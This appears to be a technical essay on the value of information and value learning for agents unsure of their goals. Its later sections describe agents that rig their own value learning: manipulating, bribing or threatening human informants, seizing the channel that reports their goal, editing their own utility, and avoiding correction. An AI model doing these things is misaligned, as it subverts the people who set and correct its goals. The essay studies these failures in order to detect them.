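All of the gain in this proof comes from the agent's ability to choose the better part. Suppose the executor values the library grant at 60 because it thinks the money is equally likely to go to shelves, which are worth 50, or the roof, which is worth 70. Once it distinguishes the two, it pays for the roof and gains 10. If the distinction is instead between a wet winter and a dry one, with the same utilities, the executor understands the grant better but can't choose the weather, so it still gets 60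 on average. London and Mohseni's definition makes both parts available as acts, though they acknowledge that there may be a limit to how precisely an agent can control its acts. Anyone applying the theorem to a real agent has to check that the agent could bring about the better part.

The strict inequality depends on the assumption that the agent gives some probability to every region of possible results. London and Mohseni also express this as a requirement that each number have a continuous distribution, but that requirement is weaker and doesn't suffice. For example, an executor might be sure that shelves and roof will turn out equally valuable, with their shared value uniformly distributed between 56 and 64. Both distributions are continuous, but the two parts never differ in value and neither falls below the hedge's 55, so reflection gains the executor nothing.

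The stronger assumption excludes that case, but it is very demanding. Read literally, it requires the agent to give some probability to utilities of any size, whereas no utility in the running example exceeds 100. The proof needs only some chance that the parts differ. But the theorem is then close to a restatement of that weaker premise, because an agent that thinks it might find a better part, and could then choose it, expects to gain by looking. The size of the gain depends on the chance. If the executor gives only a 10% chance to the split into 50 and 70, and otherwise expects no difference, the expected gain from reflection is 1. Even a small loss of utility from reflecting could cancel that gain, and the theorem assumes no such loss.

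Once the arborist and the baker distinguish the orange's seeds from its rind, they see a division that suits both better than the plain split, and the reverse division, which suits both worse. Neither can bring about the better division without the other's consent, so the single-agent theorem doesn't cover this case by itself, and London and Mohseni prove separate results for bargaining. They mention introspection, conversation and advice from a third party as ways people make such discoveries, and the arborist might need only a minute's thought and one question to the baker.

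The mathematics is the same for learning about one's goal and learning about one's options. An arborist who had always known that only the seeds mattered would gain in the same way from noticing that the seeds can be separated from the rind. London and Mohseni also allow for acts nobody has thought of yet, by including a catch-all act that reflection can split. The gain can then exceed the ceiling of 40, which covers only the acts already on the list. But an agent certain of its goal could have the same gain, so not all of it comes from goal uncertainty.

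### Goals the agent cannot yet represent

The executor that has never heard of hammerbeams has an easy version of this problem, because someone can define the word in terms of beams and walls, which the executor already knows about. The problem is harder when the agent's goal is stated using a model of the world that turns out to be wrong.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer refers to anything, and it has to translate the goal into the new model's terms before it can plan.

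De Blanc tested a way of translating an agent's goal from an old model of the world to a new one on a toy case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A program searched for a mapping between the two models that matched both the effects of moving left or right and the agent's sensor readings. In the best of ten runs, the new right-hand end corresponded to the old one, and the new middle position corresponded about equally to each of the old middle positions. The translated goal was therefore to stand at the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally impractical for large models.

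Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* shows what can go wrong without a translation. Programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build an agent to make as much diamond as possible, and they define diamond as carbon atoms each bound to four others. They let the agent consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms. When it finds evidence of nuclear physics, it can't conclude that carbon atoms have parts, so its simplest explanation is that it lives in a simulation of nuclear physics, run on a giant computer made of indivisible atoms. It then tries to make diamonds outside the simulation.

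This agent can't recover by adding memory, because its designers have ruled out the model it needs. An agent that is free to adopt the new model still needs a rule for translating its goal into that model. Memory lets it hold the richer model and compute lets it search for translations, but neither determines which translation is right. For example, carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts toward its goal, and Arbital argues that this is partly a question of value. The agent may be able to work out the answer if it has some further standard to consult, but otherwise learning more physics won't settle the question.

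### Questions with no answer

People disagree about whether borderline cases like this have answers. In a discussion of the forum post *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant argued that denying a true boundary between diamond and non-diamond means denying that there is any fact for a system to identify. Another replied that the true definition could leave some cases open, such as a diamond that someone takes apart molecule by molecule and then reassembles.

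London and Mohseni describe a related distinction that the philosopher Isaac Levi drew in 1990. An agent may be able in principle to reconcile its values but have no time to work out how before it must choose, or its values may have no unique rate of exchange. More compute or time helps in the first case but can't settle the rate in the second. In either case, Levi advised the agent to consider every possible weighting of its values and rule out any act that isn't best under at least one. Suppose the executor's 0.6 and 0.4 were weights on two values instead of credences in two hypotheses. Each of the three acts is best under some weighting, so Levi's rule would allow all three. The executor could then use other values to choose among them, but an expedition to discover the correct weight would be wasted.

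A question with no answer differs from one whose answer is out of reach. The quantum coin that someone destroyed in its sealed box did land one way, so the value of perfect information about it is well defined, although the agent can never get that information. For the uncle with no preference, there is no true goal to know, so the value of knowing it is undefined. The motive to grow is zero in both cases.

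### Goals that no evidence can separate

An answer can also be out of reach when nobody has destroyed anything, because two goals predict the same observations. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating credences, shows what happens. After evidence $e$,

$$\frac{P(\text{goal 1} \mid e)}{P(\text{goal 2} \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid \text{goal 1})}{P(e \mid \text{goal 2})} \times \frac{P(\text{goal 1})}{P(\text{goal 2})}$$

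If both goals make the evidence equally likely, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. An executor who starts at 60 to 40 will still be there after a million such observations. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it, and goals often aren't identifiable.

Suppose the executor has to infer the uncle's wishes from how he lived, and he went to the library every day. He may have loved it, or he may have preferred the chapel and been very bad at acting on his preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't decide between such explanations. They treat a person as a reward function $R$, which records what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The observer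 sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is trivial, since one can always choose a planner that produces that policy whatever the person wants.

Preferring simple explanations isn't enough to identify what a person wants from their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together, and they find several absurd pairs among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as they do. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment and succeeds perfectly. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function $R$ also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so "wants $R$ and pursues it in this way" is about as simple as "wants the opposite of $R$ and gets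 everything backwards". These results assume that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly, so better cameras and longer observation can't solve the problem.

These results depend on measuring program length in a reasonable language, and nobody has defined precisely what makes a language reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also offer only qualitative arguments that the sensible explanation of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, though the point about reversed goals doesn't need that claim. They propose adding what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, but they hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would settle the rest. An agent whose designers have built in suitable assumptions may therefore be able to learn from evidence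 that would otherwise be useless to it.

Some ambiguity remains even when the observer knows exactly how the person plans. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions different kinds of data fail to separate, even with an infinite supply of data. A well-known case is potential shaping, which changes the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ as follows:

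$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ assigns any number to each state and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. Ignoring discounting, this change to the rewards is like paying people £5 whenever they enter a room and charging them £5 when they leave. Over a whole journey the additions cancel, apart from a term fixed by the starting point, so the best plan stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) recounts a 2002 proof by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar that, in a standard model of choice with known dynamics and discounting, this is essentially the only ambiguity that behaviour leaves. If the observer doesn't know the person's beliefs either, they must also separate the effects of beliefs from those of rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is easier when one part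 is known in advance. For example, knowing that a server in a game gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing helps an observer infer the server's beliefs.

This sort of ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't need to identify a single reward function if all the compatible ones lead to the same behaviour.

The kind of data matters too. When people compare two options and make random mistakes, more often when the options are close in value, their comparisons can reveal more than flawless ones would, because the rate of mistakes shows how large the gap is as well as which option is better. But this works only if the observer is right about why people make mistakes. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who don't attend fully to what they are comparing. Someone who picks the first of two answers may prefer it, or may have barely read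 the second and picked the first by default. Without further restrictions, any reward function fits such data given suitable assumptions about attention and defaults, so neither a larger model nor more comparisons of the same kind can identify the right one.

A different kind of evidence can sometimes reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources helps if each rules out something the other leaves open, but they find that most sources leave similar things open in any one environment. Observing behaviour in several environments is more promising. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that in some games where one player responds to another, no number of samples from one fixed pair of strategies guarantees a reward function good enough to predict the responses that matter. An agent in such a game would do better to vary its own strategy than to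 build more sensors to watch the same play.

Growth can also make a harmless ambiguity about goals harmful. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward function learned in one environment may be almost unconstrained in another where actions have different effects, if rewards can depend on the state an action leads to. New equipment changes what an agent's actions lead to, so two candidate goals that were equivalent for everything it could do before may conflict once it has the equipment.

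### The usable ceiling

The most that evidence could be worth is therefore often less than the value of perfect information. To find this usable ceiling, put candidate goals that the obtainable evidence can't separate into the same group, and let the agent choose one act for each group:

$$\text{usable ceiling} = \sum_{g} \max_a \sum_{i \in g} p_i\,EU_i(a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_i p_i\,EU_i(a)$$

This equals the value of perfect information if each candidate is in its own group, and zero if all the candidates are in one group.

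Suppose the executor has credence 0.6 that the uncle favoured the library, and 0.2 each for the chapel and the school. A grant to the right building is worth 100, a grant to a wrong one is worth nothing, and the general fund is worth 55 regardless. The value of perfect information is still 40. But suppose the evidence can show only whether the uncle favoured the library. If he did, the executor gets 100. If he didn't, a grant to the chapel or the school is worth 50 in expectation, so the executor chooses the general fund and gets 55. The average is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 55 = 82, and the usable ceiling is 22. If the chapel and the school shared a building, so that one grant served both fully, the ceiling would return to 40, even though the executor still couldn't tell which the uncle preferred.

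An agent's uncertainty gives it a motive to grow only if growing could help resolve that uncertainty. An agent divided 60 to 40 between two goals will make the library grant at once if it knows that nothing it could observe or compute would separate them. The common error at this step is to treat all uncertainty as a motive to grow, which may lead someone to predict that this agent will keep adding sensors until its doubt is gone.

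Often the agent won't know whether the question can be answered. Suppose the executor in the original two-goal example thinks there is a 10% chance that a diary exists that would settle the matter, and that the diary is equally likely to exist whichever building the uncle favoured. Searching for it is then worth at most 0.1 × 40 = 4, before subtracting what the search uses up. The executor acts on their own estimate of that chance, so if they are wrongly convinced that the diary exists, they will be willing to give up as much as 40 to look for it.

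## Check that the agent would want to learn

An agent can prefer not to learn the answer to a valuable question, even when it has a resource that would answer it. Good's theorem implies that free learning never lowers expected utility, but the proof relies on several assumptions that an agent learning its own goal is unusually likely to violate.

The learning has to be free, in the sense that the agent has the same acts and utilities afterwards. The agent has to maximise expected utility, both now and later. It has to be certain that it will update by conditionalisation, which means that its new credence in each hypothesis will equal its old credence in that hypothesis given the evidence. The evidence has to be true and has to pick out one of a fixed set of exclusive possibilities. Looking and acting must not change the answer. The agent's later self has to use the answer to serve the goal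 the agent has now.

The first assumption is the least troublesome. Pettigrew (2024) explains in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that if learning involves a loss, one can subtract it from the gain, even when the loss varies from case to case.

### Evidence the agent may misread

True evidence can do harm if the agent takes it at face value. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If asked, its owner will answer "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A bet on the colour wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Someone who doesn't ask will refuse the bet, because its expected value is −1/3. Someone who asks and just believes the answer will give teal a probability of one half after either answer, and so will always take the bet. Someone who also considers when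 the owner would give each answer will infer from "teal or ochre" that the handkerchief is ochre, and refuse the bet. They gain 1/3 on average by asking, instead of losing 1/3.

An agent may also refuse evidence because it suspects that it will misread it. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, imagines Ann, who can bet on the second of two flips of a coin with an unknown bias. A small bet wins or loses $1, a large bet wins $2 or loses $10, and she can decline both. Seeing the first flip should raise her probability that the second will match it to 2/3, which makes the small bet worth a third of a dollar. But she might become overconfident and choose the large bet, which is really worth −$2. If she thinks the chance of this is more than one in seven, she does better not to look. (Neth supposes that overconfidence would take her to 0.9, where the two bets tie, so the example needs a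 slightly higher figure.)

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that AI agents should have similar doubts. Conditionalisation is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method. Even a powerful agent will probably have to approximate it, and any physical system can malfunction.

Such agents should therefore sometimes refuse free evidence, but it doesn't follow that they usually should. If Ann puts the chance of overconfidence at one in ten, she does better to look. The danger is greatest when the evidence is weak. Suppose the executor, with credence 0.6 in the library, sees a reading that is right with probability 0.55. If it always follows the reading, it gets 55 on average, less than the 60 it would get by ignoring it. If the reading were right with probability 0.8, following it would get the executor 80 on average.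 An agent that distrusts its own reasoning might therefore look for stronger evidence, or for more compute to update more accurately.

Asking can also change the answer. If the uncle who had never compared the two buildings were still alive, the question "Surely you'd prefer the library?" might give him a preference he didn't have before. And for some agents, choosing an act is evidence about the facts. Under evidential decision theory, an agent evaluates each act by what it should expect on learning that it had chosen it. Pettigrew reports a 2024 proof by Michael Nielsen that, in a broad family of theories that includes this one, free learning always has non-negative value only under a particular kind of causal decision theory.

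### Agents that dislike risk or ambiguity

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational agent may care more about bad outcomes than expected utility theory allows. In her theory, the agent starts from an act's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious executor might square these probabilities. The library grant, act A, is then worth 0.6² × 100 = 36, so the executor chooses the hedge, which gives 55 for sure.

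Now offer this executor a free reading that is right with probability 0.7. If the reading favours the library, the executor's credence in the library rises to 0.78, and A is worth about 60.5, so it will switch to A. If the reading favours the chapel, it will keep the hedge. Seen from today, that gives it a 42% chance of 100, a 46% chance of 55 and a 12% chance of being misled and getting nothing. The value of looking is

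$$0.88^2 \times 55 + 0.42^2 \times 45 \approx 50.5$$

This is less than 55, so the executor refuses the reading. An agent that maximised expected utility would gain 10 from it.

Several writers treat such refusals as a reason to reject risk-averse theories, and Buchak herself considers them a serious drawback. Neth replies that expected utility theory has the same problem, since under it agents like Ann should also refuse free evidence. For predicting growth, it matters more that the cautious executor fears being misled but doesn't object to knowing. Perfect information would replace a sure 55 with a sure 100, so it is worth 45 to this executor, slightly more than the 40 it is worth to an agent that maximises expected utility. So a risk-averse agent might turn down a cheap, weak sensor and still want an excellent one.

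Agents without precise credences can refuse evidence too. Pettigrew discusses an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on yellow or black has a 2/3 chance of winning, while a bet on yellow or red has a chance somewhere between 1/3 and 1. Under a rule called Γ-maximin, the agent picks the option whose worst possible expected value is highest, so it bets on yellow or black. Suppose the agent can first find out whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, black might have no chance, while red has at least 1/3, so the agent will switch to the bet on yellow or red. Looking would therefore replace a known 2/3 chance of winning with one that could be as low as 1/3, so the agent would pay not to look.

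One reply is that the agent could commit beforehand to its first choice, whatever it learns. The cautious executor could likewise commit to the hedge. Learning does not make an agent worse off if it can commit in this way.

### Learning that replaces the goal

The conflict between present and later selves is sharper when learning gives the later self a different goal. Suppose an agent treats its present mixture, 0.6 of goal 1 and 0.4 of goal 2, as its goal, and foresees that learning will replace this mixture with one of the two pure goals. With probability 0.6 it will then do A, which the mixture values at 60, and with probability 0.4 it will do B, which the mixture values at 40. The average is 52, whereas doing A at once is worth 60. This agent would give up to 8 to avoid learning, although an agent that was unsure of its goal would give up to 40 to learn.

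Armstrong calls this mistake the naive "cake or death" problem, after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent is divided equally between a utility function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which function is right. If it judges the results by its current mixture of the two, asking leads to either a cake worth 0.5 or three deaths worth 1.5, for an average of 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong's earlier forum post *Cake, or death!* gives the correct calculation. A cake is worth 1 if cake is right, and three deaths are worth 3 if death is right, so asking is worth 2 on average.

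The naive agent's mistake is to use today's credences where the formula for value learners uses later ones.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) seem to recommend the opposite in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They prove that an agent's ability to rewrite itself is harmless if the agent foresees the effects of doing so and judges the future by its current utility function. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command to set its own utility to 1, whatever happens in the game. If it judges the future by the utility function it will have after the change, it will type the command and stop caring about chess.

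The two recommendations agree once we correctly identify the current utility function. For a value learner, that function is the whole overarching rule, and the present 0.6 and 0.4 are only credences. Judged by this rule, learning the uncle's wishes is an improvement and overwriting the rule with a constant is a loss.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an agent that lets learning replace its goal need not be irrational. But an agent built to rank its acts by a fixed mixture will refuse to learn, whether or not rationality requires it to.

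### An agent that knows what it will hear

Correcting the formula leaves a subtler problem. Suppose the cake-or-death agent has worked out that its programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain equally divided between cake and death and cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have given up some utility to get the answer.

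An agent's present values can influence the process that is supposed to select its later ones, which Armstrong calls motivated value selection. An agent that gets its values by asking people could ask when they are tired, use leading or ambiguous wording, bribe or threaten them, or take over the communication channel and write the answers itself.

There is something odd about an agent that knows the answer will be "cake" and doesn't yet believe it. For an agent that conditionalises, the average of its possible later credences must equal its present credence. If $h$ is a hypothesis and $o$ an observation it may or may not make,

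$$P(h) = P(h \mid o)\,P(o) + P(h \mid \text{not } o)\,P(\text{not } o)$$

In the running example, full knowledge will move the executor's credence in the library from 0.6 to 1 with probability 0.6, and to 0 with probability 0.4, so its expected credence is still 0.6. If the executor became sure that the notary's register favoured the chapel, its credence in the library would already be 0, and it would gain nothing by leaving the register unread.

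A commenter made this objection to Armstrong's follow-up post, *value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*. The reply was a story about a child who knows their mother will say that taking a cookie is wrong. The child doesn't count it as wrong until she says so, and therefore takes the cookie without asking. Another commenter objected that a confident prediction of what someone will say about right and wrong is already evidence about right and wrong.

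The commenters are right about an agent that treats the answer as evidence of a fact. The cookie story describes a different kind of agent, whose goal changes when somebody speaks. For that agent the answer need not be evidence of anything, so it can try to choose the answer without violating the laws of probability. Armstrong accepted that this is a stupid way to reason, but his point was that designers have to build the averaging requirement into a system, because not every way of updating goals will satisfy it. A commenter on *Cake, or death!* blamed the agent's list of possible worlds. The problem seems to go away if the description of each world includes what the programmer would say if asked.

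Armstrong also shows that it isn't enough to check the average credence in each goal. Suppose the agent will be able to make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be the easy option. It expects to make three of whichever is easy, worth 1.5. Then a reliable source is about to tell it that the right option is the hard one. Hearing this leaves its credence in cake at 0.5, but it will now make only one of something, worth 1. If its credences respond to hearing the statement but not to expecting it, the agent will try not to hear. Armstrong therefore requires that, for every act $a$, every candidate goal and every fact $h$,

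$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{goal} \mid h, a)\big] = P(\text{goal} \mid h)$$

An agent that meets this condition and uses the correct formula has no reason to avoid free learning, but it values that learning only for its use in making decisions. Designers who want the agent to be more eager to learn could add a bonus for knowing its own values, but the agent may then avoid anyone whose testimony would make it doubt what it has already learned.

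### Choosing which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give exact definitions for these problems. Their agent learns its reward function while also trying to maximise it. A learning process assigns a probability to each reward function $R$ given a complete history $h$ of the agent's actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone fixes how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the agent merely finds out about the environment:

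$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

The environment $\mu$ specifies how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. A process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy at some point in its history can change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over everything it might observe. Otherwise, the process is unriggable.

In the example, a robot asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. The robot moves on a small grid, with its father one square to the west, its mother two squares to the east, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Reaching the money is worth 10 if its goal is banking, and reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 if its goal is medicine. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1 under either goal. Until it asks, the robot considers the two goals equally likely.

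Suppose the robot knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It walks to its mother, gets her answer and returns for the money, which takes five steps and yields 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. Going straight to the money would have yielded 9.9 under the banking goal, and would also have been better under the medical goal because the robot would have wasted fewer steps. The robot walks to its mother first only because it can't count banking as its goal until it has heard her say "banker".

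If both parents would say "doctor", the robot asks neither. It goes straight to the money and values the result at 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1). Under the goal both parents would have given it, its reward is −0.1, but it could have had 0.9 by going to the stethoscope.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this robot with one that treats the answer its mother would give as correct, even if it never asks her. The table shows the results by the mother's standard and by the first robot's own.

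| What the parents will say | Kind of learning | What the robot does | By its own reckoning | By the mother's answer | The comparison robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Asks mother, takes money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Asks nobody, takes money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks father, obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
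| The same as each other, either answer equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asks father, obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the third case the robot can't predict either parent's answer, so it can't favour banking. But it can choose which parent's answer will count, and it picks its father because he is nearer.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove that an optimal agent under an unriggable process never chooses a course that is certain to turn out worse than some other course by every candidate reward function. For any riggable process, one can relabel the reward functions so that the best policy does choose such a course. The robot does this when it walks to its mother for an answer it could have predicted.

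But unriggability isn't enough to make learning honest. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, it can reverse the goal and want the other side to win. Either way, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal. They show that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same behaviour, if the set of environments is rich enough. In the third case in the table, this counterpart uses reward functions that nobody intended the robot to have, such as one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's.

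Armstrong and colleagues suggest making learning uninfluenceable by tying the goal to what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to serve whatever goal someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can do the writing itself. If it is told to serve the goal that someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by doing so. But designers would have to specify all this rigorously in advance. Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

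### How rigging changes the motive to grow

Rigging matters most when one goal is easier to serve than the other. If every goal 2 payoff in the running example is reduced to 30% of its value, B yields 30 when goal 2 is true. The best act now is still A, worth 60. Knowing the goal would yield 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 30 = 72, so honest learning is worth at most 12. An agent that could make goal 1 the verdict would value that at 100, and would give up as much as 40 to secure it. But it would then do A, as it would have anyway. If it spent 40 units of stock on the verdict, the remaining 60 would have an expected utility of only 36 by its original credences.

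Such an agent may want more equipment than an honest learner does. In *cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, an AI can produce deaths more easily than cakes. It can ask any of 100 people called Harry, who will say "cake", or one person called Gertrude, who will say "death". An honest learner could ask anyone at random and get a fairly representative answer, but an AI that wants to hear "death" has to find Gertrude.

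In the unaltered running example, both goals yield 100, so an agent that can rig the verdict doesn't care which one it gets. It might write one down instead of learning it, and then it would need no sensors.

One way to detect rigging is to add a constant to every outcome under one goal, which makes no difference to an honest learner. If every goal 2 outcome in the altered example goes up by 100, an agent that can choose its verdict values a chapel verdict at 130 and a library verdict at 100. It will now try to get the chapel verdict. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the sound advice behind "look before you leap" is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. An agent that picks its own verdict instead makes its act depend on which answer it prefers.

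As another remedy, Armstrong proposes compensating the agent for any change of goal. If it expects a utility of 100 under its present goal and would expect 30 under the next, it gets a bonus of 70 for switching. The agent then has no reason to cause or prevent the switch, but it also has no reason to acquire anything in order to learn. And because it ignores what its later goal will need, it will sacrifice anything it may come to value for a tiny gain under its present goal.

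### Test whether the agent can predict its own verdict

The test for a particular agent is whether it can predict the direction in which learning will move its credences. Suppose the executor can question the sacristan, who would say "chapel" whatever the uncle wanted, or the librarian, who would always say "library". A careful executor learns nothing from either, so its credence that the uncle wanted the library stays at 0.6. An executor that believes whichever witness it asks can move its credence to 0 or 1 by choosing whom to ask.

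The assessor should calculate the agent's average later credence in each goal for every act it could take, including doing nothing. If the average differs from the agent's current credence by the same amount whatever it does, its forecasts are badly calibrated. If the average depends on the act, the agent can rig its learning. The assessor should then repeat the comparison separately for each fact that affects how easy the goals are to serve, because the chess player's reversal doesn't show up in the overall average.

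If the agent passes this check, the value of perfect information is a sound upper limit on what learning its goal is worth to it. If it fails, the limit doesn't hold, and the agent may acquire sensors, compute and influence over its witnesses to get the verdict it prefers, even if no honest answer would justify using those resources. Or, if it expects the verdict to favor a goal it can hardly serve, it may acquire nothing and leave the register unopened.

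## Decide whether to learn first or act now

An honest learner may still do better to act at once, because learning takes time and resources. Few sources are as decisive as the notary's register, so suppose the executor has to rely on readings, such as remarks the uncle made to different friends. Each reading points to the right building with probability 0.8, whichever building that is, and the errors are independent.

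As with the quick count of receipts, the executor follows a single reading and gets 80 on average instead of 60. A second reading adds much less. If it disagrees with the first, the two cancel out, the executor's credence in the library returns to 0.6, and it makes the library grant. So the second reading changes the executor's choice only if the first points to the chapel and the second to the library, which happens 16% of the time. Switching then raises the chance of picking the right building from 0.4 to 0.6, which is worth 20, so the second reading adds 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 on average.

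The table gives the expected utility of the best plan for each number of readings. In the third column, each reading uses 2 units of stock. In the last column, readings use no stock, but the hedge yields 90 instead of 55.

| Readings | Free | At 2 units each | Free, with a hedge of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| 1 | 80 | 78.4 | 90 |
| 2 | 83.2 | 79.9 | 92.8 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 84.2 | 94.4 |
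| 4 | 91.1 | 83.8 | 95.7 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 84.8 | 96.8 |

At 2 units each, five is the best number to fix in advance. A sixth reading brings the result down to 83.6.

The executor does better still if it decides after each reading whether to take another. If it stops as soon as one building is two readings ahead, it stops after the first two readings 68% of the time. It takes 2.9 readings on average, picks the right building 94% of the time, and ends up with 88.6. Waiting until the chapel is three ahead, while still stopping when the library is two ahead, raises this to 89.5, because the executor initially thinks the chapel is less likely.

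### Why a little information can be worthless

With a hedge of 90, one reading gains the executor nothing. The executor would need a credence above 0.9 in one of the buildings to give up the hedge, and one reading takes its credence only to 0.86 for the library or 0.73 for the chapel. Two readings gain it 2.8 and three gain it 4.4, out of a possible 10. The second reading therefore adds more than the first, whereas returns usually diminish.

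Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that information can behave like this. Whitmeyer (2024) gives a simple explanation in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. If an agent has finitely many acts worth considering, each is best over a whole range of credences. An agent well inside one of these ranges will do the same thing after weak evidence as before it, so the evidence is worthless. Free information never hurts, so if the first small amount is worth nothing and a larger amount is worth something, returns must increase somewhere in between, as Chade and Schlee (2000) explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*.

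The same thing happens when a single reading becomes more accurate. With the original hedge of 55, a reading that is right 55% of the time has no value to the executor. Its value rises to 2.4 at 60% accuracy, 10 at 70%, and 20 at 80%. A slightly better sensor may therefore be useless to an agent that would benefit greatly from a much better one.

One exception is an executor whose credence in the library is exactly 0.55. It would be indifferent between the library grant and the hedge, so even the weakest reading would help it choose. Radner and Stiglitz also assumed finitely many possible facts and readings, as Chade and Schlee note in *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, which extends the result to a more general setting.

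Whitmeyer argues that the result depends on how one measures the quantity of information. He measures it by how far the evidence is expected to move the agent's credences, for example by the average fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. He then lets the agent choose the most useful kind of evidence for any given quantity. On that measure, returns never increase, and the first small amount always has some value if the agent has a real choice to make.

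In the executor's case, for example, a reading that is right 55% of the time reduces entropy by about 0.007 bits on average, and so does a 0.7% chance of seeing the notary's register, which would settle the question. But the reading is worth nothing, while the chance of seeing the register is worth 0.7% of 40, or about 0.3. Whitmeyer shows that when evidence comes in its least useful form, the first small amount is almost always worthless. An assessor therefore needs to know what kind of evidence a new sensor would deliver, which can't be determined from a figure in bits.

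### Judging readings one at a time

An agent that looks only one step ahead can undervalue readings, just as it can undervalue small counts of receipts. For example, if each reading uses up 1 unit, the agent takes a hedge worth 90. If it planned further ahead, it could get 90.9 with two readings or 91.9 with five.

The original example has the same problem when each reading uses 2 units. If the first reading favours the library, no single further reading can change the executor's mind, so an executor that looks only one reading ahead will stop. It averages 84.6, compared with 89.5 for the better stopping rule.

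*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented in 2016, studies this problem. The agent repeatedly chooses among several options whose average rewards it doesn't know. It receives a reward every time, but it sees how large the reward was only if it accepts a fixed penalty. It aims to maximise its total reward minus the penalties.

They argue that the best strategy is to pay to learn for some number of rounds and then stop permanently. An agent that skips a round of learning faces the same question in the next round with the same evidence, but has less time left to use the answer. So if learning wasn't worth the fee in one round, it won't be worth it in later rounds. This assumes the fee stays the same and no cheaper source of information turns up later.

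Learning is also harder in this setting than when the agent sees its rewards automatically. Over $n$ rounds, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$ instead of $n^{1/2}$, because telling two nearly equal options apart can take many observations, each of which adds to the loss.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that looks more than one step ahead. The agent estimates how many observations in a row it would take to change its mind and multiplies this by the fee. It keeps observing only if the total is less than some multiple of what it expects to lose by committing now. They tested the rule over 10,000 rounds with fees of 2 and 50. It never quite beat the best of the other methods, but it was more robust to the change in fee.

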